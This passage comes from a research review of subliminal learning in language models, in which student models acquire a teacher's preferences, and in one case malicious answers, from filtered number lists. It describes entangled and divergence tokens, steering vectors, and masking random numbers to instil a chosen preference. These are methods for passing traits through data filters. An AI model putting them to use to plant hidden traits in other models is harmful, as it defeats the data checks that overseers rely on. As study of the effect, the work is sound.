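To find entangled numbers, the group gave Qwen2.5-7B the owl prompt, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for numbers among the very unlikely answers. One that stood out was 087. When they replaced the owl prompt with an instruction to love 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely answers. An instruction to love 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. These prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists worked for 7, and the two methods succeeded and failed on several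 of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists generated by that animal's teacher. The elephant was an exception, and training on number lists also had little success with elephants.

These tests are suggestive, but a prompt does not change a model's weights, so they don't establish that training on a number has the same effect as mentioning it. An account based on the output vectors of two tokens also does not directly apply to Qwen2.5, which splits numbers into single digits and so treats 087 as three tokens. Rare tokens can't explain all of the transfer either. When the group stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the rate of transfer for owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

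Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transfer still occurs without entangled tokens. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, restates this conclusion and argues that researchers have used "entanglement" to mean four different things. The first is that the probabilities of an animal and a number rise and fall together in a model's outputs. The second is that their output vectors point in similar directions. The third is that the animal can be read from the model's internal state partway through the computation. The fourth is that this state controls the answer, which researchers can test by copying it from a run with one number in the prompt into a run with another.

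Velmurugan measured all four in two sizes of Llama 3.1, which has a single token for each number of up to three digits. The tests used 18 animals and up to 1,110 numbers. The last two rows of the table average a measure over the depth of the network, so a higher figure means the link appears earlier in the computation.

| Link between number and animal | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
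| Outputs rise and fall together (correlation) | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Similar output vectors predict the answer (correlation) | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Internal state reveals the answer (depth score) | 0.259 | 0.269 |
| Internal state controls the answer (depth score) | 0.254 | 0.540 |

The changes in the first and third rows are within the margin of error. The original proposal relies on the similarity of output vectors, but this similarity predicts behaviour only weakly, and less well in the larger model. Control over the answer, however, appears much earlier in the larger model, so evidence for one kind of link is poor evidence for another.

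In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, the link between the animal and the whole three-digit number was absent or slightly negative. A positive correlation appeared only when Velmurugan mixed numbers of different lengths and averaged the score per digit, and it disappeared when he compared numbers of equal length. All of these tests use prompting on models with fixed weights, so they narrow down what entanglement could mean but don't identify what happens in training.

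### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues proposed instead that divergence tokens carry the trait. These are the tokens a teacher writes at positions where a different prompt would change its most likely next token. Suppose a list has reached "412, 53". The teacher's most likely next digit might be 3 with the owl prompt and 7 with a cat prompt, so whatever it writes there is a divergence token. At most other positions, the model would write the same token under either prompt.

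They tested the idea by changing which tokens counted towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Normally, every token in a reply counts. Masking a token leaves it out of the loss, so the student still reads it as context but does not learn to predict it. Liu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that training on divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer, and that masking them weakened it. Nief and colleagues describe the same masking result as eliminating the transfer.

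Part of this follows from the definition, because a token that every teacher would write at a given position can't identify which teacher wrote it. It is more surprising that so few positions are needed to carry the trait.

Liu and colleagues measured this in about 7,300 lists for each of two traits in Qwen2.5-7B. For each token, they computed how much a prompt for the trait raised or lowered its log-probability compared with neutral prompts. On average, the five largest changes in a list made up 71% of the total size of all its changes when the trait was giving malicious answers, and 67% when it was a preference for owls. These lists have about 39 tokens, so any five would make up 13% of the total if the changes were all equal. Choosing the largest five inflates their share, but it would still be only about 38% if the sizes followed an exponential distribution, which has many small values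 and a few large ones. The changes are therefore concentrated in a few tokens, although the calculation covers only the model's probabilities and does not measure how each token affects a student.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compares divergence tokens with data attribution, a group of methods that estimate how much each training example or token contributed to a behaviour. Filtering by divergence tokens was the most effective way to reduce transfer to students for most animals and models. Attribution sometimes traced much of the effect to only a tenth of the lists, but not reliably. The practical drawback of divergence tokens is that finding them requires versions of the teacher with other traits for comparison.

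Divergence tokens also help explain a result that does not fit Bau Lab's suggestion that students learn the teacher's probabilities from many random samples. Nief and colleagues found that the cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while the eagle preference transferred better with more random sampling. They suggest that the cat-loving teacher gives one digit a very high probability at its divergence tokens, so it writes the digit that reflects its preference every time, whereas the eagle-loving teacher spreads its probability over several digits, which only random sampling reveals.

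Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the text, but they don't explain why learning to write a 3 instead of a 7 should make a student name owls as its favorite animal. The link between the digit and the animal must be in the model. Two candidates are entanglement and a steering vector that shifts both kinds of token at once.

### Order and frequency

Cloud and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of the numbers alone carry the trait in GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same in Qwen and Gemma. According to Tang and colleagues, both groups moved numbers at random between all of a teacher's replies, which kept the full set of numbers but destroyed their order and their relation to the prompts. Transfer fell sharply in all three models, and both groups concluded that the signal lies in the structure of the sequences and not in particular numbers.

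Tang and colleagues reached a different result in small models that had only been pretrained. They took the first number from each of 10,000 replies by a biased teacher and counted how often each number occurred. They then had the untrained base model reply to the same prompts and replaced every number in its replies with a random draw from those frequencies. The resulting numbers follow the teacher's frequencies but don't depend on the prompt or on earlier numbers. These lists contain even less information than shuffled lists because they reflect only the first number of each teacher reply.

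Across four traits and three versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, students trained on these synthetic lists showed 40 to 92% as much transfer as students trained on the teacher's own lists. In four versions of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure for an elephant preference was 5 to 36%. Frequencies can therefore carry much more of a trait in one model family than in another.

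The difference may be partly due to how Tang and colleagues made their Pythia teachers. They fine-tuned them on sentences that ended with the animal's name and an end-of-text marker, and the teachers learned to stop early in other tasks too. The base model averaged 12.8 numbers per reply, while the typical average among 102 teachers trained to favor dogs was 1.9. The order of two numbers can carry little information, so it is less surprising that frequencies alone preserved so much. The teachers used in the shuffling tests wrote longer lists.

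The share of the transfer that synthetic lists preserve also changes during pretraining. For the dog preference in the main Pythia model, they preserved 62% of it at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of it at two earlier stages. When Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages, the share depended mainly on the teacher. Students that responded more to the real lists also responded more to the synthetic ones, with a rank correlation of 0.976. So the balance between frequency and order seems to depend more on how the teacher writes numbers than on what the student can learn from them.

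### Random numbers without a teacher

In all of these experiments, a teacher with the trait wrote the numbers or at least determined their frequencies. Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They filled 19,990 replies with random whole numbers between 0 and 999, all equally likely, and trained Llama-3.2-1B on them. They could change which animal the model named as its favourite by masking some of the numbers.

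Their procedure for a preference such as elephants has four steps.

1. Train a copy of the model on all the random numbers.
2. Compute a direction q in this copy's weights that separates learning to answer "elephant" from learning to answer any of 16 other animals.
3. For each number in the data, compute the gradient g of its loss and take the inner product g · q. If this is positive, training on the number should push the model toward elephants, and if it is negative, away from them.
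4. Go back to the original model and train it on the same data, with the numbers that scored lowest left out of the loss.

The original model named the elephant in 17% of its answers, which rose to 80% after training with the lowest-scoring 27% of numbers masked. The rate rose from 2% to 54% for cats and from 4% to 45% for wolves, but reached only 6 to 8% for animals the model rarely chose to begin with, such as the snake and the orangutan. Masking the highest-scoring numbers instead brought each animal's rate to almost zero. Masking numbers at random made little difference.

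This effect comes from many tokens rather than a few special ones. Long and Paulo divided the elephant ranking into tenths and masked one tenth at a time. The elephant's rate rose steadily from 1%, when they masked the tenth that favoured elephants most, to 50%, when they masked the tenth that favoured them least. Random numbers have no divergence tokens because no teacher's trait decided any of the choices. Any of the numbers may push the model slightly one way or the other.

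The information about elephants comes from the choice of which random numbers to mask, not from the numbers themselves. Long and Paulo made that choice using the model's own gradients and a list of animals. A biased teacher's prompt has a similar effect, because it makes some numbers more likely than others. In both cases the student trains on a selection of numbers, and its own weights determine how that selection changes its answers. The numbers need not mean anything, and no general table of number meanings could reveal the trait. Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ between models, and even between versions of one model with different random seeds or data orders.

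An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this interpretation with lists that a teacher did write. They took number lists from a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B teacher and ranked them by how much more likely each list was under an owl prompt than under prompts for four other animals. They split the ranked lists into six groups of 10,000 and trained a student on each. The students trained on the two highest-scoring groups named the owl in about 16% of their answers, compared with 1.1% for the base model. The other four students never exceeded 0.8%. The teacher had no preference for owls, so the students' preference must have come from the sorting. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the student trained on the top group named the owl in 8.7% of its answers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

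If the links between numbers and animals are accidents of a model's weights, disturbing the weights should create more of them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tests this by adding random noise to a model's weights, and finds that transfer becomes stronger. Noise should instead weaken links that reflect real associations in the training text, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives. The test is indirect because noise also changes many other things in a model, but the result is consistent with the differences Long and Paulo found between random seeds.

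The researchers call the work preliminary and are unsure why it works. The effect was strongest in models that, like Llama, have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, so it may be weaker in the Qwen models that most other experiments use. The scores also depended heavily on when they were computed. With scores from the original model instead of the trained copy, masking could raise the elephant's rate only to 25 to 28%, but could still lower it almost to zero. The first step of training is again a limited guide to the final result.

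### Carriers other than numbers

In the cat experiment by Li and colleagues, the preference passed through number sequences and, less strongly, through replies to random words and to medical questions. A theory about digits alone cannot explain the transfer through those replies.

Liu and colleagues tried five other formats with a Qwen2.5-7B teacher prompted to love owls. For each format, they selected the 10,000 examples whose probability the owl prompt raised most. The middle column shows the average increase in log-probability per token, which they call the preference gap. The base model named the owl in 1.13% of its answers.

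| Training data | Preference gap | Student named the owl |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up symbols in JSON, a data format | 0.117 | 9.4% |
| Made-up symbols in a table | 0.107 | 3.9% |
| Python expressions | 0.144 | 0.7% |
| Real computer code | 0.012 | 0.4% |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 0.002 | 18.7% |

The Python expressions had the largest gap but did not transfer the trait, while the mathematical solutions had almost no gap and transferred it most strongly. The result for mathematics varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and Yanagisawa and colleagues had found hardly any transfer through mathematical reasoning in the same model. Even so, the size of the gap is a poor predictor of transfer across formats. The gap measures how the prompt changed the teacher's writing, but whether learning to produce that writing changes the student's answers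 about animals depends on the student's weights and the kind of text.

### Animal names in soft labels

Soft-label distillation carries the trait more directly, because the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including ones that never appear in the text. Tang and colleagues studied a version in which the student writes the training text by continuing passages from a large collection of ordinary documents, and filters remove any text that mentions the animal. The teacher then supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position, and the student learns to match them. The student may therefore never read the word "bear" but still learn, at thousands of positions, to make it slightly more likely.

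To measure how much this matters for a bear preference in Pythia, Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. A bear-related token was among these ten more than a hundred times as often as in the base model's top ten, although most of the changes involved tokens unrelated to animals. The researchers then removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison, covering ten animals in singular, plural and capitalised forms, and recomputed both models' probabilities as if these tokens did not exist.

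When teacher and student came from the same base model, transfer dropped sharply but stayed above the level of the control students. With a larger Pythia model as the student, almost no transfer remained. Much of the apparently hidden signal was therefore the animal's name, in a place that a text filter does not reach. The rest may have come from unrelated tokens, but Tang and colleagues could not rule out words with a related meaning.

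Madl ran a similar test in Pythia and Qwen models, leaving the trait's own token out of the loss, and the trait still transferred. The more similar a remaining token's output vector was to the trait token's, the more its score tended to rise (rank correlation 0.44). Random tokens with matching frequencies passed on nothing. This supports entanglement better than the prompting tests do, because it comes from training. But related words often have similar output vectors, and Madl's test also left such words in the data. Madl argues that similarity between vectors matters more than readable meaning, because traits with few closely related tokens transferred too.

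## What changes inside the student

Training on the teacher's number lists must change something in the student that also affects its answers about animals. Blank and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that this change is mostly a single steering vector, a fixed list of values added to a model's internal activations. They argue that the prompt "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like adding such a vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's number lists learns to add nearly the same vector without the prompt. They call this process steering vector distillation.

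### The teacher vector and the student vector

For every token it reads, Qwen2.5-7B keeps a running list of 3,584 values, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its own contribution. Blank and colleagues recorded this list at the marker that opens the model's reply and computed two average differences over many number prompts x:

teacher vector = average of [h(base model, trait prompt + x) − h(base model, neutral prompt + x)]

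student vector = average of [h(student, neutral prompt + x) − h(base model, neutral prompt + x)]

Here h is the residual stream at a given layer. The teacher vector measures the effect of the trait prompt while the model's weights stay fixed, and the student vector measures the effect of the weight changes from training, without the trait prompt.

Blank and colleagues tracked the cosine between the teacher vector and the student's average shift up to that point during the first 1,000 training steps. It rose steadily for every trait but stayed near 0.1 for control students. Some of the similarity between these vectors is unrelated to the trait, because they all come from number prompts. After the researchers subtracted the part shared by all traits, each student vector still matched its own teacher's vector, and the cosines between different traits were mostly near zero.

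### Adding and removing the vectors

The alignment could still be a by-product of whatever transfers the trait. To test this, Blank and colleagues added or removed the teacher's vector while the model was writing the training data, and the student's vector while the trained model was answering questions.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector to the base model, without a trait prompt, while it writes the data | Students acquire the trait; across several LoRA settings, they named the cat about 20 times as often as the base model did |
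| Remove the teacher vector from the prompted teacher while it writes the data | Nearly all of the transfer disappears |
| Add the student vector to the base model while it answers | The trait appears without any training, though in Qwen more weakly than in the trained student |
| Reset the student's activations along the student vector to the base model's values while it answers | More than half of the trait disappears |

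The researchers repeated the tests with a teacher fine-tuned on 400 question-and-answer pairs about loving cats. Its students were less affected and named the cat 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Adding the teacher vector to the base model during data generation produced half of that preference, and removing it from the teacher prevented transfer. Adding the student vector to the base model produced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. The vectors also had large effects when the teacher wrote computer code or paraphrased ordinary instructions.

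"A single vector" is a loose description. In each Qwen test, one direction accounted for much of the effect, but the vector differed between tests. The researchers added a teacher vector from layer 23 at that layer, but removed one from layer 20 at every layer. They added a student vector from layer 10 at every layer. The strengths also differed.

### How a vector passes through filtered numbers

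A vector derived from a prompt about cats makes the model talk about cats. It also has side effects that depend on arbitrary details of that model's weights, such as making a 3 slightly more likely than a 7 after certain digits. A filter can remove every list that hints at cats, but the side effects remain in the other lists. If the student reproduces the side effects by learning the vector, it will also talk about cats when someone asks about animals.

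An invented example with two internal values shows how this could work. Suppose the cat prompt shifts them by (2, 1). On one number prompt, the score of "3" relative to "7" equals the first value, so it rises by 2. On another, it equals the sum of the two values, so it rises by 3. A student that can only add a fixed shift must learn (2, 1) to match both changes. If the score of "cat" relative to "dog" is three times the second value, it rises by 3, even though the student trained only on digits. With the first number prompt alone, the student could have learned (2, 0), which would leave the score of "cat" relative to "dog" unchanged.

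A real student could match the numbers in many other ways, so this does not explain why it should learn the vector. Blank and colleagues offer a preliminary answer. They compared training gradients on the cat-loving teacher's numbers with gradients on neutral numbers and found that the difference pointed weakly but consistently along the teacher vector. Cloud and colleagues' theorem suggests why. Its algebra also applies if the vector replaces the change in the teacher's weights, so a small gradient step on the activations that reduces the squared error cannot point against the vector. This version also covers a teacher made with a prompt, whose weights have not changed. However, training can change the activations only through the weights, and how much of the weak signal survives there depends on the optimizer.

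The vector reproduces only part of the prompt's effect on the numbers. Blank and colleagues added the teacher vector at half strength to a model without a prompt and measured how well the model predicted the cat-loving teacher's lists. The average loss per token fell from 0.727 to 0.682, about 32% of the reduction the prompt itself gives. Yet removing the vector from the teacher stopped nearly all of the transfer. Much of the prompt's effect on the numbers may therefore be irrelevant to the trait.

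### Vectors without a trait

If students learn whatever vector shifts the teacher, they should learn even a meaningless one. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering teachers with vectors instead of a prompt. Some of the vectors were random. Others made a model write like a pirate or like Shakespeare, and two, for baby talk and youth slang, barely changed its behaviour. In every case, the cosine similarity between the student's shift and the teacher's vector rose above 0.5 within 1,000 steps. But only the vectors that could change a model's behaviour when added directly produced a noticeable trait in the student, so a student can learn a random vector accurately without showing any trait.

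Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found further evidence in four models. They trained a vector to make a chosen answer likely, added it to the teacher over a range of layers, and examined where the student's activations shifted. The shift aligned best with the vector around the layers where they had steered the teacher. When they changed the range, the point of best alignment moved with it, and when they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student generally shifted the opposite way. They also froze the base model and trained only a single vector on the steered teacher's number lists, and this vector closely resembled the original. Because they steered these teachers with a vector, the experiments show how well number lists can transmit a vector, but they don't show that a prompt acts like one.

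The student may not need to match much of the teacher to acquire the vector's effect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students that copied only two to five randomly chosen dimensions of the teacher's final internal values named the cat 50 to 63% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the teacher. Each student figure averages only two runs.

Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is low-dimensional but spread widely over the model's dimensions. The success of small random subsets supports the claim that the signal is widely spread. It is weaker evidence that the signal is low-dimensional, because each dimension supplies a new measurement at every token, so a few dimensions measured at thousands of tokens could determine a complicated change. In the invented example, two number prompts were similarly enough to determine both internal values.

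Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence that the signal is simple. They tabulated the probabilities that models gave to many number lists under many system prompts, then subtracted each list's level under neutral prompts. Three underlying patterns, more than the one that a single vector would suggest, accounted for 72.5 to 90.3% of what remained, measured by squared size.

### Predicting which traits transfer

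The vector account also suggests why some animals transfer and others don't. Blank and colleagues computed teacher vectors for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, added each to the base model, and recorded how often the model then named the animal. This rate, the animal's steerability, correlated at 0.752 with how often students named the animal after training on number lists. Four animals (the raccoon, rabbit, giraffe and frog) had a steerability of zero, and none of them transferred. Steering worked for the peacock, but two passes through the data did not give the student the preference. After ten passes, the student named the peacock about as often as the steered model did. Steerability also helped predict transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

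Blank and colleagues propose that the model represents some traits too weakly for the prompt to produce a vector with much meaning. The student learns the vector anyway, but this has no visible effect on its answers. A simpler possibility is that some animals are easy to promote by any method. Long and Paulo, who used no teacher, also had little success with animals that their model rarely named to begin with. A correlation over 16 animals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

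Zhao and Zhong's test is better because it covers all the answers that a teacher's data promoted. They took the vector for each of 30 traits, added it to the base model at 0.3 times its normal strength, and measured the change in the probability of each of the 30 possible answers. They then compared these 900 changes with those that training produced. Before comparing them, they subtracted the average for each teacher and each answer, so that an answer that easily becomes more likely after any training could not create a correlation by itself.

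The vectors still predicted the pattern of transfer. For students trained on sampled numbers, the correlation was 0.80 for colours, 0.48 for animals, 0.46 for cities and 0.35 for trees. Across all twelve settings, including some in which students learned from the teacher's probabilities, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. Measures based on the numbers most entangled with each trait predicted transfer much less well, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. Zhao and Zhong stress that these results are correlational, and they did not intervene on the vectors. But the results make it harder to attribute the steerability result to generally easy answers.

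### Transfer to related traits

The same study tracked preferences as they developed and found that the specific trait emerged slowly. Before training, the model favoured blue, with an average probability of 88.5% among the 30 colours. By step 43, blue had become less likely for 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours had become more likely. Nearly all the changes at that point followed one shared pattern. The differences between teachers and the match with the prompt vectors became clearer later.

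Even then, the student did not always pick up the teacher's own trait most strongly. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's probabilities for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion had all risen by similar amounts at step 50. By the end, "red" was about 54,000 times as likely as in a control student and "scarlet" about 500 times as likely, but "vermilion" was less than 20% more likely (geometric averages over ten questions). One would expect this result if the prompt's vector mostly represents "red" in the model, though Zhao and Zhong did not test that explanation for vermilion specifically.

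They also gave teachers prompts that named two favourite colours. In 58% of pairs whose vectors pointed in broadly opposing directions, the student's preference for one colour rose above the control student's and its preference for the other fell below. This happened in 22% of pairs with similar vectors. Two preferences in one prompt can evidently interfere with each other, as two added vectors would.

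### Where one vector falls short

Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector fully explains the transfer. In Qwen, adding the student vector did not recreate the student's full preference for cats, and removing it did not eliminate the preference. All their teachers had system prompts except one, which was fine-tuned. Transfer was much weaker in Gemma-3-4B, and the Qwen results were less clear when they trained for ten passes through the data instead of two. Li and colleagues used ten passes to reach a cat rate of 91%, so the vector may matter less in some of the most striking cases.

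The steering-vector account also fails for the digit classifiers. Blank and colleagues froze the network's weight matrices and let the student train only its biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. This is the closest such a network comes to learning a steering vector. The student's accuracy stayed near chance (10%), although students that trained all their weights learned to read digits. This may be because reading digits requires a different response to each image, while a constant shift pushes every image in much the same direction. A favourite animal is a simpler trait because the answer is always the same. Li and colleagues' kernel account, which does not assume a constant shift, covers the digit case.

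Abilities in language models seem to fall between these two cases. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes students that acquired abilities, such as counting letters, from a teacher's unrelated outputs. The researchers compared these students with a single steering vector, applied at one layer and optimized directly for the same task. On counts from 0 to 10, the vector did better than a student with LoRA corrections in all the linear layers, but worse than one with corrections only in the attention layers (which combine information from different tokens). On counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's own training had left out, the attention-only student was right just 11.1% of the time, but the base model was right 0.1% of the time and the vector was never right.

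Findings on prompted teachers conflict more directly. Ethan Hadley and Eren Gultepe, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026), trained students of prompted and steered teachers, using Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The steered teachers' students shifted sharply along the steering vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The prompted teachers' students showed no such peak, even though the Llama students named the target animal almost every time. Nief and colleagues had found no transfer in Llama 3.1, so the training details matter. When Hadley and Gultepe trained only a vector on the number lists, it acquired the preference from steered teachers' lists but not reliably from prompted teachers' lists.

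Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues compared each student with the shift that the love prompt causes on number prompts. Hadley and Gultepe compared theirs with a vector from the request "Tell me about" an animal, minus the average over 55 animals. If the two vectors differ a lot, a student could match one but not the other. The failure to train a vector on prompted data is harder to dismiss, but that test used one vector at one middle layer, whereas some of Blank and colleagues' successful tests added a vector at every layer. For now, the evidence for the vector account is strongest in Qwen models, and Hadley and Gultepe's results are a good reason not to assume that it holds equally well in other models.

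### Is the channel an accident of the weights?

The account does not explain why a vector that means "cat" should affect digits. The blog post *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposed one early explanation, based on the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features must overlap (superposition). Under this hypothesis, number features happen to overlap with features for liking certain animals, and training on the numbers activates both.

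Hadley and Gultepe tested whether such accidental links carry the trait by adding more randomness to the weights. They changed each weight matrix W to

W + σ s ε

where s is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries, ε is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength. They chose the strongest noise that still let the models follow instructions, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama, where they had to leave the attention weights alone. The same noisy copy then served as teacher and student.

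The noise made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, over ten random seeds for the noise. Noise alone did not significantly change the models' preferences. The stronger transfer is evidence against a code based on learned associations, which noise should have weakened. However, noise could also strengthen transfer by making choices between digits less certain, so that the prompt changes more of them, or by making the student easier to change. Hadley and Gultepe concede that the test does not show that noise causes transfer in ordinary models. As a follow-up, they suggest giving the teacher and student different noise, which should remove most of the gain if the added links carry the extra signal.

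They go further and suggest treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers. There would then be no particular reason to expect similar lists from prompts about tigers and lions. Zhao and Zhong's results count against this stronger claim. In all 30 test conditions, transfer was stronger between traits in the same group, such as two shades of red, than between traits in different groups. Traits that shifted the probabilities of numbers in similar ways also tended to promote the same answers. The broad pattern recurred in five models, with a typical correlation between models of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals.

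The two findings are compatible if learned and accidental structure operate at different stages. A model has learned that emerald resembles green, so the two prompts shift its activations in similar ways. The effect of each shift on digits can still be arbitrary, but if it is fairly smooth, similar shifts will produce similar changes in the numbers, and a student of the emerald teacher will also move toward green.

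The accidents also cannot simply be left over from the random values a network has before pretraining. Tang and colleagues found only weak transfer between models from early in pretraining, and transfer generally grew when either the teacher or the student came from a later stage. This fits the superposition hypothesis better than leftover randomness, because a model has to acquire features for animals and numbers before they can overlap.

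### From numbers to images

If training on numbers shifts a student's activations in the same way whatever it is processing, the shift should also affect how the student processes images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images. They trained students on 100,000 number lists and no images. They then measured how far the student's internal representation of 160 unrelated images had moved toward its representation of images showing the teacher's trait. If the trait involved cats, for example, a movement of 100% would cover the whole distance between the representations of photographs of other animals and those of photographs of cats.

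Of 56 students, 53 moved in the expected direction. The average movement was 5.44% for animals and colours, 8.96% for art styles and 23.77% for patterns such as polka dots. Students of a teacher without a trait showed almost no movement toward the animals and colours (−0.08%). Depending on the kind of trait, students moved between an eighth and half as far as the trait prompt moved the teacher.

The same model also converts text prompts into the internal values that guide an image generator, Qwen-Image. When Amjith and colleagues replaced it with a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours, art styles and patterns hardly ever appeared more often, although they had shifted the student's representations at least as much as animals had. The generator apparently takes the colour of a dress mainly from the token "dress" but bases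 the choice of animal on the whole prompt, so a small shift spread over every token can change the animal but has little effect on the colour.

A constant vector accounts for much of this. Amjith and colleagues averaged a student's change over text tokens and added the result to every token of the base model. This moved the image representations toward the trait about twice as far as training had, and raised the share of cat images by 7.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the students on the same prompts. The constant vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shifts caused by the teachers' prompts. Much of that similarity was common to all the traits, but with the common part removed, every student was still closest to its own teacher. In animal students, a constant shift accounted for 81% of the change along the trait's image direction, measured by squared size, but only 44%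 of the change overall.

### A preference or only a concept

Most experiments use teachers that love the trait and then ask students for a favourite. The answers don't show whether a student has come to like cats, for example, or only become more likely to mention them. Amjith and colleagues added teachers whose prompts told them to hate the trait, or only to think about it. For owls and crimson, all three kinds of teacher moved the students' image representations toward the trait by similar amounts.

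The text answers were less uniform. Students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time, and students of a crimson-hating teacher 3%. For owls the figures were 9% and 0%. Cats gave a different result:

| Model | Named a cat as an animal it loves | Named a cat as an animal it hates |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of cat-loving teachers | 42% | 0% |
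| Students of cat-hating teachers | 39% | 20% |

The 20% average is misleading because one of the three students named a cat in 60% of its answers and the other two almost never did. Most students therefore acquired the subject of cats but not the teacher's attitude toward them. The attitude may have come from the base model, which already named cats only as animals it loved, so making cats more prominent would mainly affect its answers about animals it loves. This would also explain why students of cat-loving teachers never named a cat as an animal they hate.

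Some of the teacher's attitude still reached the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues scored English words by how strongly a student's LoRA correction pushes the model's activations toward the base model's representation of each word. With all layers included, "disgusting" ranked first for all 19 students of hating teachers, and for none of the students of loving or neutral teachers that they checked. When they scored phrases instead, "hate" followed by the trait ranked above "love" followed by the trait for 18 of the 19. A student's answers about its favourite animal can therefore fail to show part of what it learned from the numbers.

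## How the training method and the prompt decide whether the trait appears

Whether a student shows its teacher's trait also depends on how researchers train it and on the text before the question. In most experiments on language models, researchers trained a LoRA correction with the Adam optimizer and tested the student with the system prompt from training. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that the effect depends so heavily on such choices that it is an artifact of LoRA. Other researchers have found transfer without LoRA, without Adam, or without either, but they often changed the teacher, the model or the amount of data as well.

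### Transfer at different LoRA ranks

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per animal, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. The table shows how often the students named the teacher's animal.

| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
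| 64 | 10.6% | 35.3% | 21.4% | 46.3% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% | 37.1% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 10.3% |

Transfer generally rises with LoRA rank and then falls, but the peak differs between animals. The cat preference transfers best at rank 8. The paper's text puts the peak for eagles at rank 64, but its detailed results, shown here, put it at 128. The dolphin preference did not transfer at any rank, and training all the weights instead of a LoRA correction removed the effect. Rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues used, suited cats but understated how well preferences for some other animals could transfer.

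Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the numbers by learning either the digit patterns directly or the preference that produced them, and that only some ranks make the second more likely. They also split each trained correction into components and kept only the largest. At ranks below 64, this component reproduced most of the effect, which fits the view that the student learns something close to a single steering vector. They do not know why the best rank varies, but they suspect the same cause as for the effect of random sampling, which is whether the teacher favours one digit or several at a divergence token. If it favours only one, a low rank may be enough.

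### Learning rate and amount of data

These comparisons used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank. In the forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) argues that this choice created half of the pattern.

The reason is the factor α/r, which scales the LoRA correction BA. BA is a sum of r simpler matrices that are all trained at once, so at a given learning rate a higher rank tends to change the model more per step. If α stays fixed, dividing by r roughly cancels this effect. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the best learning rate is then about the same at every rank. But Nief and colleagues set α equal to r, which makes the factor 1 at every rank, so low ranks need a larger learning rate than high ones.

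Feng first reproduced the rise and fall with 10,000 lists from a teacher that preferred cats and the same learning rate. He then chose the best learning rate for each rank, excluding students that a judge model rated incoherent. Low-rank students now picked up the preference well, so the rise disappeared. The fall remained, because no learning rate produced transfer from 10,000 lists at rank 256 or when all the weights were free to change.

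More data removed the fall. With 250,000 lists, preferences for owls and dogs transferred at every rank, and as the data approached a million lists, training all the weights came close to the same level of transfer. Repeating lists helped less than adding new ones. Forty passes through 10,000 lists gave students trained at high ranks some preference for cats, but a weaker one than two passes through 25,800 lists did, even though the forty passes included almost eight times as many examples. Feng suggests that new lists supply new divergence tokens, which narrow down the traits the teacher could have. He concedes that this does not explain why low ranks need so much less data.

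The amount of data required may be somewhat overstated, because the 10,000 and 25,800 lists came from a collection that Blank and colleagues had generated with the same random seed for every request. This made the first numbers in the replies only about as varied as draws from 100 equally likely values, compared with nearly 800 for Feng's own lists.

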